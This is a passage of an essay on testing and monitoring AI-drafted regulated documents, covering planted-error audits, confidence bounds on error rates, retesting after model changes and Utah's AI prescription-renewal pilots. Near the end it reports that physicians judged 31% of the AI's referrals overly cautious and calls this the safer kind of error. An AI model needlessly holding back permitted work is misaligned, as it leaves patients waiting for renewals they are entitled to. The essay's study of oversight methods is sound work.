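Staff and software together can also do better than either alone. *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) tested software that rated how serious factory deviations were. Staff working alone agreed moderately well with the quality department's consensus (kappa 0.71). The software alone did about as well (0.74), and staff who used the software did better (0.85). But the figure for the software alone apparently comes from only 30 records, and the pilot covered two projects.

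Amin also found that the share of suggestions staff accepted was 11 percentage points lower when the software hid its reasons. Amin treats this as a benefit of showing reasons, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't show whether staff accepted the right suggestions. In the CORA study of dermatology questions, physicians accepted more wrong answers when a citation seemed to support those answers. A test therefore has to count the errors left after checking.

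### How would such a test work?

For example, a hospital may want a model to draft its discharge summaries. Before anyone sees a draft, its doctors and pharmacists write down what counts as a critical error. A wrong dose of a blood thinner or a missing follow-up scan would count, but an unexplained abbreviation might not. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to decide that the errors they found weren't critical.

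Two experts then read each test patient's full record and separately list the facts that the summary must contain. A third expert settles their disagreements. Auditors can then check the summary against the agreed list and count the missing facts.

The experts will overlook some facts too, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many. If each lists 40 critical facts and 32 appear on both lists, each expert found 80% of what the other found. The true total is then probably about 50 (40 × 40 / 32). The two lists together contain 48, so both experts probably missed about two. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same facts.

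Next, the hospital randomly assigns patients to the old process or the new one. Ordinary doctors write or check the summaries during normal shifts, with the usual interruptions. They should know that a study is under way, but not which summaries the auditors will examine. The auditors compare the signed summaries with the lists, ideally without knowing which process produced each one. The hospital needs results from both processes because three critical errors per 100 summaries is an improvement only if the old process leaves more.

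The hospital also records the total time spent on each summary. The total includes the time from opening the patient's record to signing the summary, with any drafts the doctor rejected, as well as time spent on corrections after signing and calls from pharmacists about strange doses.

This kind of test needs a large sample when errors are rare. If the old process leaves a critical error in 2% of summaries and the new one in 1%, the hospital needs about 2,300 summaries from each process to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals could have experts check 4,600 summaries so thoroughly. They can also count less serious errors, which are more common, but a process that reduces them may not reduce serious ones.

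### Planting errors in the reviewers' queue

A planted-error audit needs fewer documents because it measures the detection rate directly. An auditor puts one known error into each draft in a sample and returns the drafts to the reviewers' normal queue. The auditor then counts how many of these errors the reviewers correct, and removes the rest before anyone uses the documents. The study of patient messages by Biro and colleagues used this method in a simulation.

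If a hospital plants 40 errors in a model's drafts over three months and its doctors find 28, the detection rate is 70% (95% confidence interval 55% to 82%). The hospital can also use this rate to estimate how many of the model's own errors the doctors missed. If they corrected 140 of the model's errors in the same period, the drafts probably contained about 200 (140 / 0.7), so the doctors missed about 60. Given the confidence interval, the number missed could be from about 30 to 115.

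That estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Auditors can make this more likely by reusing the model's past errors and by deleting true sentences to create omissions. They should also keep planted errors rare, or reviewers will become more alert than usual. If one in every 50 drafts contains a planted error, a test with 40 planted errors requires 2,000 drafts.

The main ethical problem is that a planted error could hurt somebody. The software should block every altered document from release until the auditor has restored it. This is impractical if a patient is waiting to go home, so for urgent work the hospital would have to use copies of old cases, which reviewers may treat less seriously. A drug company should also use copies, because false data in a live batch record could itself break the rules on accurate records. A law firm should never plant a fake case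 in a brief it is about to file.

Reviewers should know that audits happen, but not when. If managers punish people for missed errors, reviewers may start to look for the kinds of errors auditors usually plant. Individual scores are also unreliable, because a reviewer who normally finds 70% of errors will find five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time by chance.

### How many clean documents are enough?

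Auditors can also check a random sample of finished documents against their sources. If they find no critical errors, the true rate could still be well above zero. When a share p of all documents contains a critical error, the chance that n randomly chosen documents are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

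If a sample of 299 documents is completely clean, an organisation can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. With 250 clean documents, the upper bound is 1.2%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a completely clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean documents gives nearly the same bound.

Auditors miss errors too. If they recognise only 60% of the documents that contain a critical error, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.2%. The organisation therefore has to divide its bound on the error rate by 0.6.

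| Clean documents | Upper bound, auditors miss nothing | Upper bound, auditors find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

One error in 299 documents raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, even if the auditors make no mistakes. Showing a rate below 1% would then take 473 documents with no more than one error. The organisation also has to choose the sample size in advance, because auditors who keep going until they get 299 clean documents in a row will eventually succeed, even if the true rate is well over 1%.

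An overall sample provides little information about rare kinds of document. If only five of the 299 summaries are for patients on chemotherapy, the upper bound on the critical error rate for those patients is 45%. Even a 1% rate may be unacceptable, because a hospital that writes 30,000 summaries a year would send out 300 with a critical error.

### What needs retesting after a change?

These results apply only to the version of the process that the organisation tested. A supplier can replace the model overnight, and the new drafts may look much like the old ones.

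| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | It starts writing "no known allergies" when nobody asked | Stored test cases, then a sample of new drafts |
| Somebody edits the prompt | Shorter summaries leave out follow-up tests | Stored test cases, with a count of omissions |
| The source data change | The hospital renames the medicines field and the model receives an empty list | The model's inputs, then cases that use that field |
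| Reviewers' work changes | Each doctor checks 40 drafts a shift instead of 20 | The detection rate, with planted errors |

Even an unchanged prompt needs retesting with a new model, as the Dartmouth study of patient messages suggested.

Producing new drafts for a retest is cheap. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system at Johns Hopkins University that is separate from live patient records. It contains 6,941 real patient messages, uses a fixed version of GPT-4.1 and records which prompt produced each result. The reported cost is no more than about 4.4 cents a message, or about $300 to rerun the whole set. Paying experts to check the new drafts would cost much more, so it makes sense to keep perhaps 100 difficult cases for which experts have already listed the required facts.

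The Johns Hopkins system can show that a model writes long, generic replies, which Gleason and colleagues sometimes saw, but not whether a nurse with a full inbox would correct them. The paper also gives no accuracy results for the drafts.

In Amin's pilot, the team tested high-risk models every quarter and moderate-risk ones twice a year. It recorded each model's training data, settings and test results, and logged every suggestion with the reviewer's decision and comments. For documents drafted by an LLM, an organisation should also keep the prompt, the model version, the sources and the unedited draft. Without that draft, nobody can tell whether the model or the reviewer introduced an error.

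### Why can a falling edit rate be bad news?

Between tests, organisations can monitor how much reviewers edit, how often they approve drafts unchanged and how many complaints arrive. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

A fall in the number of errors that doctors correct may mean that the drafts have improved or that the doctors are missing more. For example, doctors might correct 60 errors in January and 30 in June, in the same number of drafts. If the January drafts contained 100 errors, the doctors found 60% and left 40. If the June drafts contained only 50, the doctors still found 60% and left 20. But if the June drafts also contained 100, the doctors found only 30% and left 70. The June edit rate is the same either way, but a planted-error audit can distinguish between the two cases, because the doctors would find about 60% of the planted errors if the drafts contained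 50 errors and about 30% if they contained 100.

Unedited approvals are more informative if the software also records how long the draft was open before approval. A doctor who approves a four-page summary after ten seconds hasn't read it. A long time is only weak evidence of reading, since the doctor may have left the draft open while seeing a patient.

Complaints arrive late and reveal only some errors. A patient who doesn't know they have a lung nodule can't complain that a summary left it out. Experts may not notice gradual problems either. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the model was poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it (0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but routine use had not revealed this.

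### The case for checking less

Reviewers have limited time, so checking low-risk documents leaves them less time for high-risk ones. In a set of 1,000 documents, for example, 900 might be low-risk and contain nine minor errors in total, while the other 100 contain ten serious errors. If reviewers spend five minutes on each document and find half of the errors, they use 83 hours and miss about five serious errors. They could instead check one in ten of the low-risk documents, still for five minutes each, and spend 30 minutes on each high-risk one. If the extra time raised their detection rate on the high-risk documents to 80%, they would use under 58 hours and miss two serious errors. They would also miss about four more minor errors, but that seems a good trade.

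Medicine has some precedents for reducing human checks. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut radiologists' workload, and cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common among women screened this way (1.55 per 1,000) than among the others (1.76 per 1,000). He also describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its result on the spot. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met targets set in advance. Both examples concern a narrow task with a result that researchers could verify, so they are weak evidence for leaving a 40-page procedure unchecked and better evidence for measuring the outcome before reducing the checks.

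### The case against

The arithmetic above works only if someone can identify the low-risk documents. If four of the ten serious errors were in documents sorted into the low-risk group, about five serious errors would get through, and the new arrangement would be no safer than the old one. A message about nausea may look routine until somebody asks whether the patient could be pregnant. Using a model to sort the documents makes this worse if that model misses the same warning signs as the model that drafts them.

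Checking a sample after release also can't protect the patients whose documents contained errors, and it may reveal a problem late. If 1% of documents are wrong and auditors check 50 a month, they have a 60% chance of seeing no errors in a given month.

The law sometimes prevents an organisation from checking less. A US drug manufacturer's quality unit must approve each procedure, so the manufacturer can't switch to reviewing a monthly sample, however good the drafts are.

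Finally, experts who check less may get worse at checking. The best-known evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which endoscopists found fewer growths when working without AI after their centres introduced it. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal, which doesn't establish how large or lasting the loss is. AI can clearly help while it is in use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, it raised the detection of these growths from 40.4% to 54.8%.

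Lost skill matters even when the system is working, because reviewers need the same knowledge every day to spot omissions. A toxicologist who hasn't written a summary for three years may be less likely to notice a missing test, and someone who has never written one may not know that the test should be there. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in document review.

An organisation could find out whether its checking works by having each reviewer write one document in 20 without the model and scoring that document blind. This would also give the reviewers practice and use about 5% of the time the model saves.

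### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A renewal is a short regulated document, and a licensed prescriber is normally responsible for it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

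The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their medicine. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and test results. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

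Physician review decreases in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. Physicians then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ from these terms. Fortune (2026) describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second as a check of 10% of cases.

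If physicians found no critical errors in 250 patients' renewals across all drugs, the upper bound on the average error rate would be 1.2%, or 2% if the physicians notice only 60% of errors. But the agreement lists 192 drugs, so there would be only one or two patients per drug on average. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a wrong decision can be far more dangerous than with a vitamin. Fortune's version would require 250 renewals in each of the list's nine classes, which would be much better evidence.

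The safety protocol also doesn't specify what results the company needs before it can move to the next stage, though it names measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The state can end the agreement at any time, so it could still stop a system that did badly.

### What have the first results shown?

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. According to Fierce Healthcare, either the first or a second physician approved 97%. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious, which is the safer kind of error for a new system.

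The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, which could only raise the rate. To find renewals that the first physician had wrongly approved, a second would also have to recheck some of the 91% in which the first had agreed with the AI. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases from information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about an important symptom.

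The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians can agree and both be wrong. The slides also mention an independent evaluation and stricter requirements for using patients' health records.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update. The state has not published a comparison with how often ordinary prescribers renew a drug they should have stopped. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the AI is safer than the process it may replace.

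The pilot has moved slowly. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. In October, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

### Should Utah let the AI work unchecked?

Supporters point to patients who can't easily see a doctor. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) mentions provider shortages and the cost of care as obstacles to renewal. Human review also carries risks, because a patient can run out of blood pressure tablets when the clinic has no appointments.

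The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that renewals aren't low-risk paperwork. A prescriber may need to notice that the patient's condition has changed, that a blood test is overdue or that a new medicine interacts with the old one. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first stage. That is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later stages.

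Earlier results may also stop being good evidence of safety when the system changes. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knows where the AI was too cautious. The tuned system might also approve some renewals that the old one rightly referred. The protocol doesn't count patients separately for each version, so it doesn't clearly require the count to restart after a change. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that vendors may make significant changes to a tool with less scrutiny once customers have accepted it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

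Utah's newer pilots improve on some of this. An app from Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels, which are much less dangerous than blood thinners. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, and then checks at least 10% each month. Finding no errors in the first stage would only show that the error rate is below 3%, but that may be enough when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin.

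Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that it will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148 and that outside evaluators will assess it. HealthDay reports that the company needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight. This is a better safeguard than a patient count because the state can ask for evidence first. For blood thinners, it could require 498 renewals in which the checking physicians find no critical error. That many are needed to show a critical error rate below 1% if the physicians find only 60% of errors.
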